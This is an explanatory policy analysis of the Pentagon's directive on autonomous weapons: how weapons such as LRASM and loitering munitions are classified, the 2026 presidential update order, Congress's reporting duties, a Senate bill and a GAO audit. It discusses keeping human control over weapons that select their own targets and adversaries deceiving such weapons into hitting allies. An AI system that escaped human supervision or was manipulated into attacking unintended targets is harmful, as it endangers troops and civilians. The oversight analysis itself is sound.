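Tactics used to be a more dependable safeguard than they are now. Scharre and Horowitz give the example of the German Wren torpedo of the Second World War, which ran straight for 400 meters and then homed in on the noise of a ship's propeller. Firing it into an empty sea would have wasted it, so submarine crews had a practical reason to find a ship first. Crews have no such reason with a drone that can search for an hour and tell a tank from a truck. The directive forbids commanders to send an exempt weapon to search for targets without approval, but a crew could break that rule without modifying the weapon.

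### A missile that picks one ship in a fleet

The US Navy's Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM) has been at the center of this dispute for more than a decade. Gubrud described a video by Lockheed Martin, the missile's manufacturer, in which the missile avoids unexpected threats, searches for an enemy fleet, identifies the one ship it will attack and plans its approach, all without contact with a person. In 2013 he asked officials whether the missile was autonomous and got no answer. A *New York Times* reporter later confirmed that the Pentagon classified it as semi-autonomous.

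The Navy also describes the missile's guidance algorithms as "semi-autonomous." *Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM)*, a page from NAVAIR, the command that buys the Navy's aircraft and their weapons, says the algorithms pinpoint specific targets from less precise information. Lockheed officials say the missile can destroy specific targets within a group of ships, according to Warrior Maven, a military technology site.

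The 2023 text supports the Pentagon's classification better than the 2012 text did, because it lists "a particular flotilla of enemy vessels" as an example of a specific target group. If an operator has selected the flotilla, a missile that attacks the carrier instead of an escort is choosing among selected targets, which the definition allows. The missile would be autonomous if the Navy intended it to attack a different group of warships when it could not find the flotilla.

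This reasoning is weaker for longer-range missiles. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Navy asks Lockheed Martin for artificial intelligence (AI) to double the range* (2025) gives a range of 200 to 300 miles for an early version of the missile and about 1,000 miles for the newest, in which AI helps to distinguish targets and coordinate attacks. If the missile flies at 550 miles an hour toward a fleet that can move at 30 knots, then after a 250-mile flight the fleet could be anywhere within about 16 miles of its last known position. After 1,000 miles, it could be anywhere within about 63 miles, an area 16 times larger, at more than 12,000 square miles.

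The newest version can exchange information with satellites, and an updated position would shrink that area. If the enemy jams the link, though, the missile has to search much as a loitering munition does. Scharre and Horowitz argued for treating homing missiles as semi-autonomous partly because such missiles have a narrow field of view and a short search time. The directive's definition does not limit the size of the search or the age of the operator's information.

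### Loitering munitions that recognize targets

Many newer loitering munitions can recognize targets but wait for a person's approval before attacking. Noah Tan's 2026 article for Just Security describes the Altius 600 and 700, drones made by the American company Anduril. With Anduril's Lattice software, they can recognize and track targets and coordinate attacks as a group. Anduril has marketed the Altius as having an operator "on the loop", who supervises and can intervene. But the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must make the final decision on each attack.

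Under the directive, a drone that waits for approval is semi-autonomous and exempt from senior review, while one that attacks unless somebody stops it is autonomous and needs that review for any offensive mission. Engineers might be able to turn the first into the second by changing a setting. For this reason, Gubrud called weapons that need only a "go" from a person "nearly autonomous" and wanted rules for them too. The directive requires a review if a military service deliberately makes such a change, but not if the drone merely could be changed.

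Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a weapon is autonomous or semi-autonomous, as a dispute over the Turkish Kargu-2 drone showed. A 2021 United Nations report described the drone's possible use in Libya against supply convoys and retreating fighters, without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drone was fully autonomous, which its manufacturer, STM, disputes. The lack of a data link does not prove that it was, because an operator could have selected a particular convoy before losing contact with the drone or launching it without a link.

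### Attacks that continue after the link fails

Early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, could keep pursuing a selected target after losing their data link. They are semi-autonomous because the operator had already chosen the target. The drones in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on airfields deep inside Russia, are harder to classify. According to Tan, operators selected the final target groups, but drones that lost the signal could still adjust their course, identify targets and prioritize them.

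An American version of Spiderweb would probably count as semi-autonomous too. The bombers parked on one airfield are a discrete group, and they are unlikely to move in the last minute of a drone's flight, so the drone would find the same aircraft the operator saw. A drone designed to fly on to a second airfield and look for bombers there would be autonomous.

### A swarm whose targets have scattered

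In Tan's test case, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a particular formation of tanks that reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have split up to hide. Tan considers it uncertain whether the drones may then search for individual tanks, even inside a fixed area, and thinks this would arguably break the link to the operator's original judgment. If the swarm's attack then violated the law of war, it would also be unclear how far the commander who approved the first target was responsible.

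A tank moving at 20 miles an hour could be almost seven miles away after 20 minutes, so the formation could be spread over about 140 square miles. Software that recognizes a model of tank cannot distinguish tanks in the original formation from those in a neighboring unit. If the drones attack every tank of that model in the area, they are attacking a type of target rather than a specific group. A swarm that a service designed to do this needs senior review, just like one that operators send out from the start with orders to destroy any tank in a given area.

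The swarm could remain semi-autonomous if a surveillance drone had followed each tank since the operator selected the formation. On a looser reading, the tanks would still count as a selected group wherever they went, and a program office could use this to exempt from review a weapon that in practice searches for and attacks tanks across a district. The directive's examples (a flight of aircraft, a formation of tanks, a flotilla) are all groups that travel together, and the directive does not explain what happens when a group separates. The Department could add a sentence requiring a weapon to stop when it can no longer tell the selected vehicles from others like them.

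### When AI recommends and a person approves

A weapon is still semi-autonomous if AI finds every target, as long as an operator decides which ones to attack. The definition does not set a minimum time for that decision or require the operator to have information from any source besides the AI. If software recommended 400 targets during an eight-hour shift, a single officer working without a break would have 72 seconds for each. Even if the officer approved all 400, the weapon would still count as semi-autonomous because a person had selected every target.

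Some dependence on computers is normal in modern war. Scharre and Horowitz describe a pilot who fires at an aircraft too far away to see and relies on a computer's interpretation of radar signals. They count this as a human decision, which is reasonable because the pilot also considers the aircraft's altitude, speed and identification signals and the wider situation, and so has grounds to doubt the computer. An officer who sees only a recommendation and a confidence score has much less information for judging whether the computer is right, but the definition does not distinguish between the two cases.

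The general standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" could distinguish between them, since the US government does not count reflexive approval as much of a judgment. But no senior official has to verify that an exempt weapon meets the standard.

The directive applies only to weapon systems, so it may not cover software that only gives advice. This matters for the Maven Smart System, which the military uses for intelligence and targeting. In March 2026 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg made Maven a program of record, an established program with its own funding, according to *Defining Autonomy*, the 2026 CSIS paper. As long as Maven advises and people select the targets, it needs no senior review, however many strikes begin with its recommendations. Tan writes that in the war in Iran, AI was already automating or advising on parts of the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target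 to striking it.

### Is the software itself a weapon?

Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue in the CSIS paper that the Pentagon should treat the software that runs the kill chain as a weapon system itself. They distinguish autonomy aboard a drone from autonomy in the "orchestration layer", the software that combines sensor data, assigns tasks and coordinates many drones at once. Their main example is Delta, the Ukrainian battlefield software that helps manage about 400 types of drones. A strike by one small attack drone still takes three to six people, and Bondar and Mande think only software can reduce that number. They expect the orchestration layer to eventually make decisions from detection through attack.

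Their proposed definition covers "any agent" that can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator, whether it is inside a munition or is the software that commands one. They argue that the current definition is already based on function, but that people still apply it only to the drone or missile that delivers the force.

For example, software at a headquarters could detect an enemy rocket launcher, select it as a target and send its coordinates to a missile battery, which would fire an ordinary satellite-guided missile without anyone's approval. Officials who examined the software and the missile separately could conclude that neither was an autonomous weapon, because the software has no warhead and the missile only flies to the coordinates it is given. Together, however, they would select and attack a target with no operator involved.

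The existing text may already cover this combination. Scharre and Horowitz wrote in 2015 that a weapon system includes the munition, launcher, sensors, communications links and targeting process, even when these are on different platforms. On that reading, the battery and the software together already need senior review. But the directive does not say this. It refers readers to the department's military dictionary for the meaning of "weapon system", so the CSIS definition would at least remove the doubt.

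The proposal would do less about software that recommends targets, because the new definition would still apply only to software that acts without further intervention. If an officer approved each target, the software would fall outside the definition. Bondar and Mande also write that the directive would cover any agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". That test is far broader than their definition and does not follow from it. It could cover a program that plans fuel deliveries to a bomber base. To cover influential advice but not fuel planning, the Pentagon would need a different test, such as how often people depart from the software's recommendations and what else they know when they decide.

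Bondar and Mande want the military to adopt this kind of software faster, but they do not explain how the senior review would handle a program that changes constantly. Allen suggested an answer for retrained AI models in his 2022 commentary for CSIS. The senior officials would approve the process for producing new training data and testing each update, and would list in advance the new features that require another review. He compared this to how regulators handle software updates in cars. This approach could also work for targeting software, although the officials would have to trust tests they had not seen.

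### Updating the definitions without replacing them

Tan thinks the Pentagon should clarify its definitions rather than overhaul them. He wants the department to show how they apply to current weapons and how narrowly an operator must define a specific target group. He also wants it to decide how to classify "agentic warfare", the company Scale AI's term for AI systems that plan and carry out actions in several steps, because he thinks the present definitions leave their status unclear. He warns that contractors will describe their products in whatever terms win contracts, which gives the department a reason to settle the terms itself.

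Tan's title rejects an overhaul, but he shares some of the CSIS paper's concern about software. He accepts that autonomy may come to lie in a network of connected platforms instead of a single weapon, and that this would make definitions that focus on the weapon harder to apply. He and the paper still disagree about the remedy. For the imagined missile battery, a worked example in the glossary would be enough, and it would not change how familiar weapons are classified. Clarifying the definition would not bring AI recommendations into the review, because the present definition clearly excludes them.

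The case for keeping the core definition is that it does not depend on any particular technology. Scharre and Horowitz note that people use "autonomy" to mean three things: a machine's relationship to the person in charge, its complexity, and the task it performs. The directive classifies a weapon by who selects the target, regardless of how complex the machine is. A definition based on machine learning could have excluded the Israeli Harpy, which runs on ordinary software. It could also have included a hypersonic missile that used AI only to steer, a use that Allen considers irrelevant to the directive.

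Gubrud's definition would also still apply as technology changes, and it would be easier to check because nobody would have to establish what an operator had selected. But it covers many homing missiles and torpedoes, so the senior officials would have to review large numbers of familiar weapons or write a long list of exceptions. Gubrud accepted this and proposed such a list for a treaty. Scharre and Horowitz thought that a definition covering "wide swathes of existing weapons" was almost certainly wrong. Their objection is persuasive for a torpedo that homes in on the ship in front of it, but less so for a missile that might have to search 12,000 square miles of sea.

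Reliably applying a definition based on the operator's role requires reliable evidence of what the operator did. Gubrud suggested that weapons keep an encrypted record of each human decision and the data behind it. Similarly, a Senate committee's June 2026 draft of the annual defense bill would require systems to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would also write the existing review into law. With such records, an investigator could distinguish an officer who had studied a target from one who had approved 400 in a shift.

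## Can the Pentagon rewrite or drop the requirement on its own?

Yes, the Secretary of Defense or the Deputy Secretary can weaken or remove the senior review by signing a new version of the directive. Neither needs the consent of Congress or the officials who conduct the review. A 2023 law requires the department to tell the congressional defense committees about any change within 30 days, but it does not let them block one. In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update to the directive by early September. No new version was publicly known by early December, so it is still unclear what will happen to the review.

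### A rule that its authors can change

The directive firmly binds officials below the Secretary and Deputy Secretary of Defense. A service secretary cannot field an autonomous weapon without the required signatures, and an under secretary who dislikes the procedure still has to take part in it. The Secretary and Deputy Secretary also have to follow the directive while it is in force, but either of them can sign a document that changes or cancels it.

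The Deputy Secretary's power to sign a new directive weakens the limits on the waiver. Waiving the review for one weapon requires an urgent military need and a request from one of four senior officials, but signing a new directive requires neither. Suppose the reviewing officials rejected the Air Force's hypothetical radar-hunting munition, and none of the four would request a waiver. The Deputy Secretary could still add an exemption for weapons that attack only air-defense equipment, which would free the munition and every later weapon of the same kind from review. The 2023 revision added a similar but smaller exemption for supervised guns that defend uncrewed ships.

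The main restraint on Pentagon leaders is that people would notice a change. Officials can keep a waiver secret from the public, but a directive has to reach the thousands of people who apply it, and outside critics compared the 2023 text with the old one almost line by line. The United States has also cited the directive in United Nations talks as evidence that it handles such weapons responsibly, and that argument would be weaker without the review. A leader who thought the review was slowing the military down might accept these political consequences.

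If the Pentagon dropped the senior review, lawyers would still have to review each new weapon, because other directives and the law of war require it. Pentagon leaders could rewrite those directives too, but not the law-of-war treaties. Congress could prevent them from changing or dropping the senior review by writing it into law, as a Senate bill would do.

### What the president ordered

A single sentence in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on June 5, requires the Secretary to issue an update to Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by September 3. It also requires a review of the directive every year to keep up with AI. The update must ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. It must also fit the memorandum's four general aims: faster adoption of AI, use of commercial technology, assurance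 that systems work properly, and accountability.

The memorandum does not mention the senior review, its exemptions or the waiver, so officials could comply by editing a few paragraphs or by designing a new approval system. Canceling the directive would violate the memorandum, because there would be nothing left to update or review each year. For now, the Pentagon can drop the senior review on its own, but it would need the president's agreement to drop the whole directive.

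Supporters and opponents of the review can both cite the four aims. An official who thinks six signatures are excessive could point to the aim on adoption, which calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and to the memorandum's introduction, which accuses earlier administrations of imposing "undue bureaucracy". But the aim on assurance calls for rigorous testing and for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", which is close to what the senior officials already have to verify.

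Two of the memorandum's definitions, read strictly, would even make approval harder. A robust system must maintain its performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions", whereas the directive's lists require tests in realistic conditions. A controllable system is one whose operation and outcomes people can monitor, and which they can correct "as needed". Nobody can monitor a missile that has lost contact after launch, so a service would have to argue that it controls the missile in some other way, such as by correcting the software in missiles it has not yet fired.

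The memorandum also ordered the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to submit standard methods for testing national security AI within 120 days, by October 3. These methods could help fill a gap in the directive, which requires "sufficient" testing without defining that term. But they are for national security AI in general, and a method that suits a program that summarizes intelligence reports may reveal little about a weapon that an enemy is trying to fool.

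### A review every year

The department's general rules already required it to update or cancel directives within ten years, so CSIS slightly overstates the change when it describes the annual review as the directive's first fixed revision cycle. The new cycle is ten times as frequent, though, and is the first tied to progress in AI.

Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that a policy on this technology can be out of date six months after its adoption, which is an argument for frequent revision. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision, told the same outlet that he and his colleagues had written the text to adapt to new technologies. The core definition has lasted since 2012, which supports Horowitz's view. But Rounds's concern is also reasonable, because a yearly review could settle open questions, such as what a swarm may do when its targets scatter, that might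 otherwise wait up to ten years.

Frequent changes would also create a problem for weapons that take years to develop. If a program needed four years to get from the first senior review to the second, the rules could change four times in between. Under the 2023 directive, a weapon needs review if officials have not already approved it "in accordance with this directive". It is unclear whether an approval under an older version would count. A military service could argue that it would, since the directive has kept the same number, but a cautious lawyer might want the officials to confirm the approval under the new rules. The department could prevent this dispute by adding one sentence that says whether existing approvals still count.

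### Where the update stands

Just Security described the update as pending on July 24. On December 5, 93 days after the deadline, no new directive was publicly known. The department may still be drafting it, or may have signed a version without publishing it. The memorandum does not require publication, but if the department has signed a new version, it would have to tell the defense committees in Congress.

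A delay would not be surprising. Horowitz said in May 2022 that conversations about updating the directive were under way, FedScoop reported, and the new text came out more than eight months later. The president's deadline allows about a third of that time. Nobody outside the government can enforce it, because the memorandum states that it creates no rights that anyone could assert in court.

There is no new text yet to compare with the 2023 rules on approvers, exemptions and waivers. When one appears, small edits will deserve as much attention as large ones, since a one-word change in 2023 altered the waiver rule.

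The latest known official statement on the directive dates from mid-June, when drafting had barely begun. An unnamed defense official told NOTUS that department policy ensures "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that responsibility for the lawful use of AI rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". The statement did not cover who would approve weapons in future. If the new directive required a human in the loop for every attack, it would be much stricter than the present one, and senior officials would have almost nothing left to review. But "critical operational decisions" could mean only the decision to launch, which a person makes even for a weapon that then finds its own target.

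### Senator Gallego's questions

A week after the president's order, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a hasty update. Gallego (2026) argued that weaker safeguards could endanger American forces. An autonomous weapon might attack American or allied troops, or civilians in the host country, which might then bar American forces from its bases or airspace. An enemy would therefore have a reason to cause such an accident by deceiving a weapon that the Pentagon had fielded too soon.

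The second danger gets less attention than the first, but it is plausible. An enemy who tricked a munition into hitting an ally's radar might gain more from the ally's anger than from the loss of the radar. This is a reason to test weapons thoroughly against a clever opponent. The directive already requires such testing, and a new version could keep that requirement even if it reduced the number of signatures.

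Gallego asked six questions and requested answers by June 26:

- How will the new directive prevent friendly fire, including friendly fire that results from AI targeting recommendations?
- Has the department assessed whether adversaries want to use accidents to undermine American access to allied territory?
- How is it balancing rapid adoption against the risk that adversaries will manipulate the weapons?
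- What protects civilians in host countries?
- Does the department brief allies about autonomous weapons in their territory or passing through it, and how often?
- Who is responsible for limiting and responding to civilian harm, and does the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops such weapons, have its own staff for this?

Gallego's questions do not address whether the three-official review will continue, who will conduct it or when the Deputy Secretary may waive it, so even a detailed reply could leave the review's future unclear. He asked about targeting recommendations, but the review does not cover those as long as a person selects the targets.

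Hegseth's office had not replied when NOTUS interviewed Gallego the following week, before his deadline. Gallego warned that taking people out of decisions to kill would make it easier to go to war. The 2023 text already allows the military to leave people out of those decisions for weapons that the senior officials approve, so his objection applies as much to the existing policy as to the update.

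Horowitz was less worried about the update. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons, and he suggested that Congress pass a law to keep people central to decisions about force. Commanders have good reason to avoid weapons that might hit their own troops, but less direct reason to worry about an ally's airspace or a distant civilian radar. Officials responsible for the whole department are better placed to consider those risks.

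### The department's case for speed

The department argues that the United States is falling behind its adversaries in uncrewed systems. In a Department of War memo, *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems*, Hegseth writes that those adversaries together produce millions of these systems a year, while the United States "has been slow to field these capabilities at scale". He calls drones and autonomous systems the most consequential battlefield innovation of this generation. The war in Ukraine supports this view. CSIS estimates that drones now carry out about 80 percent of strike missions on both sides.

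Hegseth has applied the same reasoning to AI. In January 2026 he called for an "AI-first" force and told the department to make suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. This demand led to a dispute with the AI company Anthropic. The Arms Control Association took the instruction as a sign that the department would reassess its own earlier restraints. The senior review is one such restraint, because it can stop a lawful weapon.

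Much of the case for speed, however, has little to do with the senior review. Remotely piloted drones don't need senior approval, no matter how many the Pentagon buys, and supervised defenses against drones are mostly exempt too. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force said it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat", but the spokesperson was probably not referring to the senior review.

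The argument is stronger for drones that have to fight where the enemy jams radio links. CSIS warns that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems and learning from every engagement. But CSIS concludes in the same paper that nobody has yet fielded a drone that is autonomous from start to finish, and that Russia has come closest with the V2U. By that account, Russia's lead is smaller than the warning suggests.

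CSIS recommends that the US military start experimenting with autonomy in training and exercises. The Pentagon can do that under the present rules, because the senior review does not apply to experiments. The review could cause delays later, when a service wants to turn a successful experiment into a weapon for operations. The department has not shown that the review has delayed any weapon. It will not confirm whether any weapon has been through the review, so outsiders cannot tell how much time, if any, a shorter procedure would save.

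### New organizations for autonomous warfare

While the department was supposed to be rewriting the directive, it was also reorganizing the offices that buy and develop autonomous weapons. The oldest of the new bodies, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, took over the Replicator drone program in late 2025 and works on software for drone swarms. CSIS puts the group's first budget at $225 million and the department's request for fiscal year 2027 at roughly $54 billion. With that much money for autonomy, the group is likely to produce weapons that need senior approval.

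At the end of June 2026, Hegseth created the post of portfolio manager for unmanned systems, popularly known as the "drone czar". The manager reports directly to Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg and takes over unmanned programs from the military services, including those for all ground vehicles, all small aircraft and almost all vessels, according to Breaking Defense (2026). Inside Unmanned Systems' *Pentagon Consolidates Unmanned Systems Under New Portfolio Manager* adds that Hegseth's memo also placed the Autonomous Warfare Group and the counter-drone task force under the manager, though both keep their existing staff arrangements. A spokesperson would not tell DefenseScoop whether anyone was filling the post temporarily (*Hegseth realigning DOD's scattered unmanned and autonomy work under new drone boss*).

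The most ambitious change is Autonomous Warfare Command, a new headquarters under a four-star officer. In April, Hegseth had told Congress to expect a smaller "sub-unified" command within an existing one. On September 30 he instead announced a full command, which *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) describes as a response to an acquisition system that could not keep pace with technology.

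The department aims to have the command working by October 1, 2027, according to a one-page plan of November 30 described by Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. By the end of December, it intends to consult Congress on giving the command powers to buy equipment and act somewhat like a military service. It intends to send the president its choice of commander by January 7. Vincent writes that a new command of this type must be authorized by law. Under the plan, if Congress does not act, the Secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". The department thus expects to need Congress's help to create a drone command, but it could abolish the review of autonomous weapons without Congress.

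### Who would ask for the review?

None of the three bodies is known to have a part in the senior review. The 2023 directive predates them all and does not name them. News reports describe the portfolio manager's duties as running and combining programs, and Vincent reports that the November plan covers the command's staffing, powers and deadlines. Neither account mentions approving weapons under the directive.

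The reorganization could still disrupt the review, because under the directive only the heads of the military departments, defense agencies and field activities, and Special Operations Command have the duty to request it. That covers weapons from the Autonomous Warfare Group as long as the group belongs to Special Operations Command, but the portfolio manager is not clearly one of these officials. If the Navy hands a robot boat program to the manager, the Secretary of the Navy might reasonably assume the manager will request any review the boat's weapons need, while the manager could point out that the directive gives that duty to the Secretary.

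Autonomous Warfare Command would create a bigger gap. Special Operations Command is the only combatant command on the list, presumably because it buys some of its own equipment. The new command may soon do the same on a larger scale. Its weapons would still need approval, but no named official would have a duty to request it. The update the president ordered is an obvious chance to add the command and the portfolio manager to the list.

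The reorganization also concentrates power in the Deputy Secretary's office. Feinberg oversees the portfolio manager in charge of most drone programs, can waive the review for any weapon in those programs, and can sign a new directive. Kathleen Hicks was in a similar position when she ran Replicator, but it covered far fewer of the department's drones. The portfolio manager cannot request a waiver under the current directive, but a revised one could change that.

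## What can Congress and auditors learn about the review?

Congress should be able to learn the basic facts about the senior review, but the public learns very little. Three laws require the Pentagon to tell four congressional committees when it changes the directive or waives the review, and to report to them each year on its approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The department is not known to have published any of these notices or reports. Congress's auditors published a study of the Pentagon's AI guidelines in October 2026, but it was not about the senior review. The approving officials need evidence from the office that independently checks weapons tests, but the Pentagon has halved that office's staff.

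### Three duties to report

The duties come from three successive National Defense Authorization Acts, the yearly laws that set defense policy and authorize military spending. The table draws on the Congressional Research Service and, for waivers, on the legal text of *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws.

| Law | What the Pentagon must report | When |
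|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024 act, section 251 | Any change to the directive, with a description and the reasons | Within 30 days |
| Fiscal 2025 act, section 1066 | The approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons | Every year through 2029 |
| Fiscal 2026 act, section 1061 | Any waiver, with its rationale, its expected duration and a description of the weapon or technology | Within 30 days |

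All three kinds of report go to the "congressional defense committees", which are the armed services and appropriations committees of the House and the Senate. The committees can object, but the laws do not let them block a waiver or a new directive.

Section 251's duty to explain changes would have been useful in January 2023, when a one-word edit let a single official request a waiver. The department would have had to tell the committees what it had changed and why. The same duty now applies to the update that President Trump ordered in June 2026. The Secretary's deadline to sign it was September 3, and signing that day would make the explanation due by October 3.

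The rule on waivers is the most specific of the three. It requires officials to state how long they expect a waiver to last. The directive sets no time limit, so this requirement at least makes them think about one, though "until the end of the war" would probably be acceptable. The rule also covers waivers under "any successor directive", so the Pentagon cannot avoid it by reissuing the policy under a new number. But the notice can arrive after the weapon has been used. If the Deputy Secretary waived the review for the imagined radar-hunting munition on March 1, the Air Force could launch hundreds before the committees learned of the waiver on March 31.

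Weapons covered by a new exemption in the directive would not need waivers, so the committees would receive one notice about the exemption and none about the weapons.

The yearly report is the only one of the three that deals with approvals. It is therefore the most useful for learning whether any weapon has gone through the review, which officials have refused to say in public since 2023. In the fiscal 2026 act, Congress added legal reviews to three of the items that the report must cover, so the committees should learn about the lawyers' part in these decisions as well as the senior officials'.

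The yearly report concerns "lethal" weapons, but the directive also requires senior approval for autonomous weapons that use non-lethal force against people. A robot boat that chose swimmers as targets and drove them off with painful noise would need six signatures but might not appear in the report. The reporting requirement also ends in 2029. Unless Congress extended it, a weapon that passed its first review in late 2026 and took four years to develop would reach its second review after the last report.

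None of the three duties covers decisions that a weapon is exempt from review. The directive requires programs to document those decisions, but the records stay inside the department. Congress would not automatically learn that the Navy had classified a long-range missile as semi-autonomous, or how a program office had concluded that an old approval still covered a weapon with new software. It also would not automatically learn about software that recommends targets to an officer, because that software needs no review. Committee members can ask about any of this, but they first have to know about it.

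### Who gets to read the reports

A waiver notice must be unclassified, but it may have a classified annex. The department could put the weapon's name and capabilities in the annex and leave only a short general description in the unclassified part. The notice goes to a committee, and the law does not require the department or the committee to publish it.

If the department obeys the law, the committees can conclude from a year without a waiver notice that no waiver was granted. Outsiders cannot conclude this, because they do not see the notices the committees receive.

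Congress could ask for an unclassified count of reviews, refusals and waivers. A total covering several years would make it harder for a rival to tell when the first review took place.

### A bill to write the review into law

Reports do not stop the Pentagon from dropping the review. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (April 2026) sets out stronger options for Congress: putting the directive's requirements into law, requiring more notices, or restricting money for developing or using autonomous weapons.

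In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee drafted a fiscal 2027 defense act that would write the existing review into law and add criteria for testing. According to the Arms Control Association, the language mostly follows a bill that two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, introduced on June 8, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it into the base text. The draft also includes much of a proposal by Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat whose own bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 4682* (2026), concerned human judgment in the use of force by autonomous weapons. Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor in Tbilisi, told Small Wars Journal (2026) that Congress was responding to a fear that such weapons could kill civilians without any clear human decision-maker.

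The draft keeps the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and tries to give it more content. Commanders and operators would have to be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. More concretely, a system would have to:

- allow human operators to supervise it
- include a way to intervene or to end an engagement
- include fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control
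- give the people in charge adequate monitoring data
- keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets
- comply with international law, the rules of engagement and department policy

These conditions could be much stricter than the present standard. The radar-hunting munition is supposed to work when the enemy has jammed its radio link, but an operator cannot take manual control without that link, so the draft, read literally, would forbid the munition. It would also leave senior officials few weapons to review, because most of the difficult cases are weapons that work out of contact. A looser reading would accept a timer that disarms the munition when it leaves its search area. The committee presumably did not mean to forbid most autonomous weapons while keeping the review, but it would be safer to specify the intended reading in the text than to leave it to the department's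 lawyers.

The draft's limit on lethal force would not by itself ban any weapon that the senior officials could approve today, despite headlines suggesting a prohibition. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the draft essentially bans lethal force by AI or autonomous technology "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". The directive already requires such judgment and still allows weapons to find their own targets. The Arms Control Association notes that the committee largely endorsed the Pentagon's embrace of lethal autonomous weapons and urged it to "maximize uses" of the technology. The draft does clearly prohibit AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, and the military from using AI to monitor or target individuals in the United States.

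If Congress wrote the review into law, a Deputy Secretary could no longer remove it with a signature, but flaws in its rules would be harder to correct. The current directive is unclear about when formal development begins for some fast programs, and it does not require the new Autonomous Warfare Command to request reviews. If Congress copied these flaws into law, the department would need another act of Congress to fix them. A short law could avoid this by setting only the essentials, such as the two approvals and the officials who give them, and leaving the details to the directive.

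The draft's most original idea is a repository of incidents, which would collect data on system failures, unintended behavior and near misses. Existing reporting duties cover officials' decisions, so the repository would add information about how weapons behave after those decisions. Suppose the munition locked onto a civilian weather radar during an exercise and broke off only because it ran out of time. Nobody would have been hurt, and none of the current reports would have to mention it. With the repository, officials considering another weapon with the same image-recognition software could learn about the problem. Approvers could also get some of the information they lack when deciding how much testing is "sufficient". The repository's usefulness would depend heavily on whether units reported near misses honestly, which people are more likely to do if a report does not end their careers.

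### Where the bill stands

Congress is not known to have passed the bill by early December 2026. The House Armed Services Committee approved its own version on June 4, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). The House version would handle the matter differently, by requiring updates to the department's policy on AI and autonomous weapons. The Senate committee voted 18 to 9 to send its version to the full Senate, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*.

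The bill then stalled. LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) records that senators voted 50 to 46 on July 14 to begin considering it, but such a motion needs 60 votes to pass. Supporters tried again on July 27. In November, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a summary of the separate funding bill, still cited the authorization act by its Senate bill number, S. 4784, which suggests that it had not yet become law.

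Even if the Senate passes the bill, the two chambers must agree on a single text, and negotiators could weaken or remove the provisions on autonomous weapons. They have until January 3, 2027, when the present Congress ends and any bill it has not passed expires. Until legislation passes, the directive is the only basis for the review.

### The October 2026 audit

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has access to the department that reporters and campaigners lack. On October 14, 2026, it published *Artificial Intelligence*, a report on "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's name for its approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy. A Senate report on the fiscal 2025 defense bill had called for a study of how the department carries out and oversees its guidance on the subject. Whether senior officials review autonomous weapons properly is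 a separate question, and neither of GAO's recommendations concerns Directive 3000.09.

The audit is still relevant to the review, because the approving officials must verify that any weapon with AI follows the department's ethical principles and its responsible AI strategy. The strategy, adopted in 2022, sets out 64 tasks, 29 of which were unfinished as of April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Officials would therefore be checking weapons against a strategy that the department had not fully carried out.

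GAO surveyed ten parts of the department between June and August 2025 and asked each about one AI project. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) lists them as the Army, Navy, Air Force, Marine Corps and Space Force, three defense agencies, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. The projects included automatic target recognition and agentic AI, meaning software that carries out tasks in several steps. Officials counted 378 AI projects across the department in February 2026 and thought the true number was probably higher, so the survey covered fewer than 3 percent of them. GAO warned that the results cannot show how common any problem is.

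Four of the ten respondents said that none of their project's requirements were aligned with the six Responsible AI tenets set out in a 2021 memo. Seven said that the system's outputs would be continuously monitored after deployment, and three did not know. Six said their offices had identified risks in using the system in operations, while the other four had not.

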